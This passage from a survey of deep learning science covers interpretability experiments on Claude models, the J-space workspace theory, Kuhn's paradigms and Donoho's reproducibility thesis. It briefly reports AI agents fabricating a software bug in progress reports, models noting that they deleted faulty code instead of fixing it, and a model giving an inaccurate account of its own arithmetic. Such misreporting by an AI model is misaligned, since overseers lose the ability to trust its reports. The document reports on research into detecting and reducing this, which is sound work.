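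An experiment with rhyming shows why it helps to look inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, a line of verse ending in "grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to pick a rhyme only at the end, because it produces one word at a time. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the earlier words in the line to lead up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word of their own, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan or their tools miss some of the plans.

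According to Jeffrey, in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* (2026), a model in another of Anthropic's experiments used different internal mechanisms for the statements "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red". A person might have expected it to check both against the same store of knowledge. The difference may help to explain why models contradict themselves.

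### From neurons to features

To describe a mechanism, researchers first need to identify its parts. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single number in one of the network's layers. In networks that recognise images, individual neurons sometimes had a clear role. Amodei describes one that detected cars, partly based on whether wheel detectors were active below the car. In language models, however, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

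The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several of them. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Bridges | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 alone cannot distinguish bridges from taxes. A text about a dog on a bridge produces the sum of the dog and bridge patterns, which is 0.5 on neuron 1 and 0.87 on neuron 2. If all three concepts appeared together, their patterns would cancel to zero, as if none were present. Superposition therefore works best when only a few concepts apply at a time, as in most sentences.

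Researchers can try to recover the patterns by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. They record the first network's activity x on a large amount of text. The autoencoder has many candidate features, each with its own pattern dᵢ, which has a length of 1. In the simplest version, it calculates how active each feature is and uses the patterns to build a copy of x:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

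copy of x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts wᵢ, bᵢ and dᵢ to reduce

(distance between x and its copy)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises every active feature. In the example, dogs at 1 and bridges at 1 reproduce the activity exactly. Dogs at 2, bridges at 2 and taxes at 1 also reproduce it exactly, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The penalty favours the first solution because its activities add up to 2 instead of 5. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy.

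They then label each feature by reading passages that activate it, or have another AI model do this. Amodei's examples include a feature for hesitating or hedging and one for genres of music that express discontent.

Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They trained it to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers, the part of the transformer that Shazeer modified in 2020. With it they built a replacement model that has features in place of the original neurons. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later ones, remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

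The replacement's activity does not fully match the original model's. The researchers make up the difference with "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, so the graph does not explain how those patterns arose.

### Testing whether a feature causes an output

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions Texas might have no effect on the model's answer. To find out, researchers change the feature's activity and check whether the answer changes. In one demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

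Lindsey and colleagues used more specific changes to investigate how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state and then recall its capital. The attribution graph suggested it did both, so the researchers tested the two-step route in the original model.

| Change to the model's activity | Answer |
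|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

The last result is the most informative. Suppressing part of a network can disrupt it in many ways, but replacing the Texas features with California features is very unlikely to produce California's capital by chance. The researchers had found the California features with a separate prompt about Oakland. If the model relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the replacement should not have produced Sacramento.

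The interventions can be much stronger than anything that happens in normal use. For example, to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues activated the synonym features at six times their strength on a prompt that asked for a synonym. The change took effect only when the multiplier reached about four. An intervention that strong might work through a route that the model rarely uses. Also, their method holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, which the method does not guarantee.

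### How a model adds 36 and 59

The researchers also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They recorded how active its features were on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then traced the calculation of 36 + 59. They found two paths running in parallel.

| Path | What it combines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A sum near 92 |
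| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | A sum ending in 5 |

The answer needs both paths. The approximate path gives a sum of about 92, the last-digit path gives a final digit of 5, and the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be off by up to four in either direction without changing the result. The last-digit path uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do.

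When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced its calculation in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before, so the explanation did not describe what the model had done. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned a different procedure for doing it.

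The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sums. In an astronomical table, it helped the model predict that a measurement that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that they had identified a reusable part of the model rather than something that happened on only one prompt.

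The two paths answer the question of mechanism for some sums, but not the question of why training produced them.

These successes are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Words the model does not write

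In July 2026 Anthropic published research on a different way to read a model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which successive layers read and update. The researchers measured how a small change to this list at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. In symbols, for a layer ℓ,

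J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at layer ℓ)

The activity consists of many numbers, so J is a matrix. Multiplying the activity at layer ℓ by J, then applying the model's usual output step, gives a score for every word or piece of a word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring ones are those the activity would tend to make the model write in a typical context. The averaging matters because a pattern might strongly promote "spider" in one unusual text and do nothing in the other 999. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens because a matrix of slopes like J is called a Jacobian.

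The researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

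They use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity made up of small combinations of these word patterns. About 25 patterns are typically active in it at once. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity but seems to have an outsized effect on reasoning. The researchers split their measurements of 90 intermediate concepts into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the outside part from influencing the J-space.

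The J-space matters for some tasks but not others. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Before the replacement | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
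| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model can therefore use the fact that the text is Spanish without going through the pattern that determines its answer about the language. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with a theory of the human brain in which most processing is automatic and a small "global workspace" makes selected information available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

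To test the comparison more broadly, they suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment judgements hardly changed. Performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell below that of a smaller, unaltered model, so Anthropic's summary for general readers oversimplifies when it says that the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

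Performance on mathematics problems held up much better when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space. This suggests that written reasoning can help produce the answer, even though the model's later explanation of 36 + 59 was wrong. Researchers already use such reasoning to look for misbehaviour. Jeffrey reports that they have found notes in which models wrote that they had deleted faulty code instead of fixing it.

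### What brain scientists made of it

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who originated a neuronal version of the workspace theory. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the two describe replacing one concept with another as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Studying a network like an organism has a practical advantage over studying a human brain, because researchers can copy the network exactly, record all its activity and repeat an experiment with one change. They can do none of this with a human brain.

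Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also proposed testing the theory by gradually changing a model's input to see whether the J-space would change suddenly, as awareness does in people. A faint stimulus either enters a person's awareness or fades away, and near the threshold the same stimulus can do either. Gurnee and colleagues later blended the input patterns for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", varying the mixture from all one country to all the other. In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled close to the activity for one country or the other.

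A theory about brains had led to a measurement that engineers might not have thought of, and the result roughly matched the theory's prediction. But the transformer only partly resembles a brain. A brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions and keep an idea active, whereas activity in a transformer passes through the layers once for each piece of text. Dehaene and Naccache also note that 25 active patterns is well above the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory. Further analysis suggested that the patterns overlap and represent only about six coherent ideas.

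### How much depends on human judgement

Someone has to decide that a feature means "Texas", but the passages that activate it may have something else in common, which a researcher looking for geography could miss. Lindsey and colleagues describe their simplified diagrams as "subjectively determined", and they chose which examples to publish.

Their main safeguard was to fix the labels and groups before measuring the effects of an intervention. If "Texas" had been the wrong label, replacing those features with California's would probably not have produced Sacramento. This protects individual findings better than the overall picture, because a correct account of Dallas and Austin is little evidence about the three quarters of prompts on which the method gave no satisfying insight.

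The Jacobian lens relies less on labels, since its words come from the model's own vocabulary, but researchers still have to interpret those words. For example, "prompt" and "injection" appear separately, and a reader must recognise that together they refer to a kind of attack on AI systems. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three ideas are connected. Researchers cannot make sense of some lists, and they do not know whether these contain noise or something they have failed to recognise.

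Repeating the work on another company's model is a stronger check. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose parameters are public. In his part of the commentary, he calls the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming. He is less sure about its finer properties, which he thinks may have other explanations or may not carry over to other models.

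Findings about one network may not apply to another, which is a weakness of studying networks like organisms. Biologists can expect what they learn about one mouse's heart to apply to other mice, because the animals share ancestors and a common body plan. Nothing guarantees that networks from different companies are similar, and companies replace their models often. Replicating a finding in other networks is therefore more important than replicating a finding about one mouse in another.

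### Full explanations or useful tools

A method can find features that people understand and still do worse than a simpler method at a practical task. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported on using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message that were not in the training examples. Detectors built from autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which multiply a model's internal numbers by weights fitted to labelled examples and add up the results. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

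This was a serious disappointment, because people had hoped that features would capture a model's real concepts and so generalise better than a quick statistical fit. But a probe can look only for something that a researcher has already labelled, whereas an autoencoder may reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. The experiment did not test that use. Probes can also detect information that a model contains but never uses, as Gurnee and colleagues point out.

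The result contributed to a wider disagreement about what interpretability is for. Lindsey and colleagues say their goal is to reverse engineer how models work. In late 2025 Nanda's team announced that it would move away from seeking near-complete explanations and judge its methods mainly by their performance on concrete tasks. Supporters of reverse engineering can argue that a tool that works for reasons nobody understands may fail on the next model. The best argument for Nanda's approach is how much remains to be explained. After years of work, Anthropic estimated that it had found only a small fraction of the features in a medium-sized model. A researcher who must explain everything may also never know whether the latest method is an improvement.

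The two groups are not completely separate. Nanda considers the existence of an internal working memory "by far the most interesting" of Gurnee and colleagues' claims. He is only "somewhat persuaded" of their lens's practical value, and expects it to be most useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour that researchers can then test in other ways.

Gurnee and colleagues also interrupted a model during various tasks, asked it to reflect on its conduct, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In each of 27 test cases, the model had to write a progress report after an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. On a scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it.

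Their theory predicts that training a model to talk about honesty in one situation should put related concepts into its J-space in another. After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent there. When the researchers suppressed 176 such words, the score rose back to 0.22, while the same suppression left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test, of hidden instructions to deceive users, suppression reversed only part of the improvement. The experiment still depends on some judgement, because an AI model graded the reports and the researchers used a hand-made list to help select the 176 words. But it is a better test of understanding than a plausible diagram, because the researchers used the theory to find a new way to train a model and a change that undid most of the benefit on one of the two tests.

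### The goal of an MRI for AI

Amodei hopes researchers will eventually be able to examine a model much as doctors examine a patient with an MRI scan. They would scan the model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, adjust its training, and scan it again to see whether the adjustment had worked.

In April 2025 he said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035).

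As early evidence, Amodei described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is the right kind of test because the organisers knew what the flaw was. It does not show how often the tools would find a flaw that nobody had planted, or how often they would indicate a flaw in a model that had none.

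False alarms matter because serious misbehaviour may be rare. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in 100 of 100,000 conversations. A detector that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce 5,085 alarms, of which fewer than 2% are correct. Investigators could still use the detector to choose which conversations to examine, but an alarm alone would not establish that the model had behaved deceptively.

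Nanda's comments from July 2026 suggest that the 2027 goal was still some way off. He expected the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives and did not expect it to reliably flag everything important in a model, adding that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar". Anthropic's target of detecting most problems is easier to meet, so his remark does not prove that the company will miss it. But Hubinger, who works there, was still asking for new auditing techniques in September.

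## Whether the 2020s brought a scientific revolution

People who work on deep learning often call its rise a revolution, although they have no agreed explanation of why training works or what trained models are doing. Most date it to 2012 rather than the 2020s, and they use the word "revolution" for different kinds of change.

### What people mean by the word

In December 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented AlexNet, a network that had won that year's competition to label ImageNet photographs. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio later named AlexNet as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution, and counts 2013 as the first year of a "paradigm shift". Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), said that benchmarks such as ImageNet "catalyzed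 the deep learning revolution". He said that neural networks had carried a stigma, and that people began to change their minds only after seeing striking results on a familiar test. These researchers use "revolution" to mean that a technology began to beat its rivals and the field switched to it.

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, thinks this story credits the wrong thing. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he agrees that something fundamental has changed, but he says the change is in how researchers work together. Others hope for a revolution in understanding. Simon and colleagues write that a successful theory of training "would be transformative, paradigm-setting", which implies the field does not have one yet.

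The best candidate for a revolution that began in the 2020s is the general-purpose model. Developers used to train a separate network for each task. With GPT-3, in 2020, people could often get a new task done by describing it or giving a few examples in the prompt. Holtzman and Tan (2025) say in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that nearly every major capability of language models was first unlocked through prompting. General-purpose models changed how people used and studied networks, but developers still trained them by gradient descent.

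### Kuhn's terms

The term "paradigm shift" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. One of his examples was the chemistry of burning.

A paradigm is the set of theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Many eighteenth-century chemists, for example, believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. Normal science is the everyday work of applying a paradigm to more cases and making it more precise, as these chemists did when they used phlogiston to explain rusting and breathing. An anomaly is a result that the paradigm gives scientists no reason to expect. Tin should have become lighter as it burned and lost phlogiston, but 100 grams of tin produce about 127 grams of ash. Scientists usually tolerate anomalies or explain them away, as a few chemists did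 by proposing that phlogiston had negative weight.

In a revolution, scientists replace their paradigm with one that contradicts it. Antoine Lavoisier argued in the 1770s that burning metals take in a gas from the air, which he named oxygen, and most chemists agreed with him by the end of the century. Kuhn thought that revolutions also change the standards for a good answer, which makes it hard to compare two paradigms neutrally. A revolution can also leave scientists without an explanation they used to have. Chemists had explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do by supposing that all metals contain phlogiston, and Lavoisier's chemistry did not replace that explanation.

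### How well deep learning fits

Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, find that deep learning closely matches Kuhn's account of paradigms and normal science. In its narrowest sense, a paradigm is one solved problem that others imitate, and AlexNet's success on photographs persuaded researchers that neural networks would succeed elsewhere with more work. They extended the networks to language and games, then to areas where the networks were weak, such as causal and logical reasoning. When a network did badly, they could change a hyperparameter or blame a lack of data or computing power without giving up on networks. Kuhn also regarded new specialist journals and societies as a sign that a group had acquired a paradigm, and in 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a deep learning conference.

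By this standard, much of the deep learning research of the 2020s was normal science. Shazeer's gated layers and Hoffmann's ratio of training text to parameters improved an accepted method.

The idea that a scientific revolution begins with anomalies, results that the old theory cannot explain, fits deep learning less well. In earlier computer vision systems, people designed the features of an image to measure, and a simpler method learned to classify them. That method was often a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The winning ImageNet entries got 28% of photographs wrong in 2010 and 26% in 2011, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. In 2012, AlexNet, a deep learning system, got about 15% wrong, and the runner-up got 26% wrong. The older methods had been improving slowly, but they had not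 failed a prediction as phlogiston theory did.

AlexNet's success was surprising because it had about 60 million parameters for 1.2 million training photographs and a loss function with many local minima. But researchers worked out most of the puzzle after they had changed methods. Zhang's team published its experiments with random labels in 2016, and Belkin's team described double descent in 2018. Kuhn argued that anomalies help drive scientists out of a paradigm, but these became prominent after the field had already moved to deep learning. Wilson denies that these anomalies contradict the older theory.

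Kuhn's point about standards fits deep learning well. Suppose method A gets 20% of cases wrong after training on 1,000 examples and 15% after a million, while method B gets 40% and then 5%. Judges will prefer one or the other depending on how much data they think is normal. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet moved the field towards tests with plenty of data and computation, where deep learning does best. A chart they reproduce from OpenAI shows that the computation used for leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 (about 1.4-fold growth a year) and every 3.4 months afterwards (more than 11-fold).

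Some older methods, however, are still used alongside deep learning, whereas chemists could not sensibly keep phlogiston for some reactions and use oxygen for the rest. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists boosting, which combines many weak predictors, among the approaches that faded from AI research around 2014. Companies still use it widely on tables of business data, where it often does as well as a neural network.

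### A revolution without a theory

Dotan and Milli point out that a type of model can organise research the way a paradigm does without being a theory. "Use a neural network" is not a claim about the world that an experiment could refute. They therefore ask whether theory is as central to paradigms as philosophers have assumed.

The physicist Freeman Dyson distinguished scientific revolutions that start with a new concept, which explain old things in new ways, from those that start with a new tool, which reveal new things to explain. The telescope was a tool of the second kind, because Galileo used it to find moons around Jupiter that nobody had been trying to explain. Deep learning fits Dyson's description of a tool-driven revolution better than it fits Kuhn's description. Since 2012 it has given researchers new things to explain, including grokking, models that plan rhymes, and scaling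 laws.

Deep learning has also changed other sciences. A medical researcher who uses logistic regression gets an estimate of how much smoking raises the odds of heart disease. A deep network trained on the same records may predict the disease better without providing that estimate. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015, the use of deep learning has grown faster than overall scientific output in all four broad domains it covers. The use of logistic and linear regression has stagnated or grown more slowly than the fields themselves.

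Andrews (2025) argues that science still needs theory, because machine learning, like any method of generalising from data, has to start from theoretical assumptions. In the medical example, somebody had to decide what counts as heart disease and which patients' records were comparable.

### Donoho's three ingredients

Donoho claims that the rapid progress of the past decade came from shared data, shared code and open competitions on a common task. A journal published his article in 2024 with 16 discussions, according to *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024).

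Suppose a team in Seoul announces a better image classifier. A student in Toronto downloads the code and data, repeats the experiment in minutes, changes one part and submits the result to a public leaderboard. If the score is higher, the team in Seoul can start its next experiment from the student's version. The shared data make the two scores comparable, the shared code means neither side has to reconstruct the other's method, and the competition gives both the same score to improve. Donoho says that progress is slower when any of the three is missing.

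| What researchers share | What is missing | What they cannot do | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | A competition | Agree on a task and a score | Exploratory data analysis |
| Data and a competition | Code | Build on the winner's method | The $1 million Netflix Prize |
| Code and a competition | Data | Compare results on the same cases | Clinical research on private records |

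Donoho calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility" and thinks that without it, researchers could not have made the same progress within a decade. He also suggests that deep learning was replaceable, because other designs that are easier to explain could have matched AlexNet in 2012 and, with the same investment, might have led to equally successful successors. This is hard to test, since a design that matches AlexNet with hindsight would not necessarily have led to anything like GPT-3.

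History supports Donoho on the importance of competitions. In the 1980s DARPA began to fund contests with fixed data and scores in areas like speech recognition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits this policy with helping to move AI from hand-written rules to machine learning. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, also trace the present field to a new idea of progress in the 1980s, but they are much less pleased with the outcome. They argue that when only record scores win prestigious publications, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". The thousands of people Donoho sees improving one another's work could also all be working on the same kind of model, as Koch and Peterson argue. This narrowing would help explain why rival approaches faded so quickly.

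Donoho also describes a change in what counts as knowledge. In a field that works this way, a paper reports how a program performs on a particular dataset by a particular measure. Since anyone can run the program, he says, the literature becomes a record of computations and is "simply, true". But Nguyen distinguishes repeating a result from repeating the conclusion drawn from it. Rerunning a program may confirm that method A scored 91% and method B 90%, while a different dataset or better hyperparameters for B could reverse their order. An accurate record of scores therefore may not show which method is better or why.

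### What happened when companies stopped sharing

In 2023 Donoho complained that, apart from Meta, the big laboratories often shared neither data nor models. He called their lead "likely temporary" because he thought they could not afford to raise training costs another hundredfold or thousandfold over the next decade, while an open community would keep improving.

Progress since then does not fit Donoho's theory well. FrontierMath Tier 4 resembles the Netflix Prize in his table, because companies compete on a common test but do not share their methods, and Epoch AI also keeps most of the problems private. Yet these companies raised the best score from near zero to near the maximum in little more than a year. However, Donoho's decade has seven years left.

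His defenders could reply that the three ingredients still work together inside each company, where large teams share code, data and internal tests. The companies also started from public work, including the transformer and the scaling laws. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim. If sharing within a few rich organisations is enough, worldwide openness helped start the rapid progress but may not be needed to sustain it.

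According to *From inference to prediction*, other researchers could in principle replicate the deep learning models of 2015 to 2021. Donoho's account fits that period best. Secrecy since then has probably hindered efforts to explain models more than efforts to improve their performance. Neel Nanda could check Anthropic's findings about internal working memory on a Qwen model because that model's parameters were public, but no outsider can retrain a leading closed model with one change to see what caused its behaviour.

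### Three approaches to AI and what each understood

Nguyen compares deep learning with the two approaches that dominated AI before it. The comparison is clearer if one asks whether each approach could answer the questions of method, mechanism and prediction.

| Approach | What researchers understood best |
|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | Mechanism: they could trace every step |
| Classical statistical learning | Method: theorems limited the error on new data |
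| Deep learning | Prediction, in part: formulas forecast the loss |

Nguyen fairly credits both older approaches with more scientific understanding than deep learning has, but researchers did not fully understand the systems they built with either one. A programmer who could follow every rule in a symbolic system still could not predict which real situations would make it fail. A support vector machine may come with a guarantee and still base its decision on thousands of stored examples that nobody can summarise.

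The neural network tradition is also about as old as symbolic AI, so deep learning was a long-standing rival that won, rather than a new idea that answered a crisis. Nguyen says its supporters accepted less understanding from the start, because they let the network find its own representations instead of specifying them. Their approach succeeded once computers and datasets were large enough. This sacrifice of understanding resembles the losses Kuhn described, in which a field gains a more successful paradigm but gives up explanations that the old one provided.

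Nguyen does not think the loss has to be permanent. Giving models conventional programs as tools recovers some of the old clarity. But he expects AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, to reduce clarity, because their behaviour adds complexity to networks that people already cannot explain.

### Forty years of calls for a science

In 1988 Pat Langley, an editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, published an editorial called "Machine Learning as an Experimental Science". He wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, varying the learning method or the task and measuring the effect. The field did become experimental. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, compiled a public collection of datasets on which anyone could compare learning programs. In a 2011 editorial, Langley regretted how much of the field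 had narrowed to such comparisons.

In *The Science of Deep Learning*, Yarin Gal (2015) compared researchers to people who make fire by rubbing sticks together and try different kinds of wood without learning why fire is hot. He asked them to propose explanations, derive predictions and try to prove the predictions wrong. His example was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. His theory implied that the uncertainty of a trained network's answer could be estimated by running the network several times with different neurons off and measuring how much the answers varied. It also implied that a network processing a sentence should keep the same neurons off from the first word to the last. He posted a draft paper on the second prediction and invited readers to suggest experiments that might refute it.

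Rahimi and Recht made their complaint about alchemy two years later. Biderman and colleagues returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, objecting that developers usually correct a finished model instead of finding out how training produced the fault. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place.

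They propose judging theories by criteria that Kuhn set out in 1977: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other theories), scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (the power to reveal new phenomena). They say most AI research does not produce theories that anyone could judge by these criteria. Their model of a good prediction is Charles Darwin's. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a similarly long tongue existed. Naturalists found it more than forty years later.

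Research on memorisation has had a smaller success of the same kind. Before running experiments, researchers predicted that a language model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first tests found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to move from predictions like this to correcting a training run in progress, and eventually to designing training that gives a model chosen properties. That last stage is far off. A developer who wants an image generator to show women in a profession as often as they work in it cannot achieve this by using the same proportion in the training pictures, and nobody knows a training method that works.

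Researchers keep making these calls partly because they are easy to publish. Holtzman and Tan's paper appeared in a conference track reserved for position papers, and *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) is another position paper, from the month before Biderman's. So the number of such papers is poor evidence that the field is in crisis. Researchers have also acted on some of the earlier calls. Langley asked for experiments and got them, and Santurkar's team ran the kind of test that Gal wanted on batch normalisation. Later authors want more, and some object to the benchmark contests that grew out of the earlier reforms.

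The incentives have changed less, since a developer whose models keep scoring higher has little reason to find out why. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge the "undeniable success" of engineering without theory, but argue that its gains are fragile because success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next.

Kuhn arrived at the idea of a paradigm after spending a year among social scientists. He was struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate, because physicists and astronomers seldom did. Deep learning researchers resemble the physicists when they train and test a network, but they still disagree, much as the social scientists did, about what would count as explaining one.

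## How newcomers and outsiders judge the field's knowledge

People who come to deep learning from other subjects differ in what they count as an explanation. A cryptographer expects definitions and proofs, while a physicist looks for a simplified case with an exact solution, so they judge the field's knowledge differently. Newcomers also often remark on things that people in the field have stopped mentioning.

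### Barak and the cryptography of the 1970s

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, worked on cryptography and computational complexity before he took up machine learning in about 2018. That year, in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, he compared the machine learning that Rahimi had called alchemy to cryptography before it had foundations. He also defended theorists who start with the simplest cases, arguing that someone who wants to understand a terrain, rather than find one set of keys, can sensibly begin where the light is good and work outwards.

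In *Puzzles of modern machine learning* (November 2019), he made a closer comparison, to cryptography in the late 1970s. Public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the recipient can read, had just been discovered. He wrote that cryptographers then had promising techniques and great intuitions but "did not really understand even what security means".

The RSA system of 1977 shows what they were missing. In a toy version, anyone can encrypt a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 5 becomes 26. With a large enough number in place of 33, nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation without the secret key. But suppose a general will send either 2 for "attack" or 5 for "retreat". A spy can encrypt both and see which one matches, without reversing anything. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a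 definition of security that rules this out. Roughly, seeing the encrypted message must not help a spy with realistic computing power work out anything about the original. A system that meets this definition has to mix in random numbers, so that the same message looks different each time it is encrypted. Cryptographers could then prove that a system was secure if some well-studied mathematical problem is hard.

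Barak found that machine learning had no comparable definition of its problem. Theorists like to state a goal, such as minimizing training loss, and accept any procedure that reaches it. He described a network for which this goal fails. It sorts pictures into cats and dogs, has 1,000 training pictures and can fit any labels for 20,000 pictures. Some setting of its parameters labels the 1,000 training pictures correctly and 19,000 others wrongly. Its training error is zero, but it behaves like a network trained on data with 95% wrong labels and does worse than a coin toss on new pictures. Another setting labels the 1,000 wrongly and the 19,000 correctly, so it does well on new pictures despite failing in training. Low training loss is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, and the procedure matters as well as the goal.

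He hoped and believed that machine learning would turn from an art into a science, as cryptography had. That change is harder for machine learning because cryptographers could replace a system they couldn't analyse with one designed around a proof, whereas developers have little reason to replace a model that works, and nobody has a definition of a good translation or a good joke to design a new one around.

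By June 2022, Barak had become less hopeful about a single theory. He wrote on his blog, Windows on Theory, that he strongly suspected no full theory of deep learning exists and that different aspects of it need different approaches. He had come to see training as more like teaching a student than fitting a curve. Algebra exercises do not harm a student's calculus, for example, whereas a statistician usually finds it harder to learn from two mixed sources of data than from each separately. He also noticed, in Meta's log of a large training run, that engineers had changed the optimiser partway through and considered swapping the fixed function inside the layers. Such changes make little sense in curve fitting, but they resemble what teachers often do when a student is stuck, which is to try a different approach.

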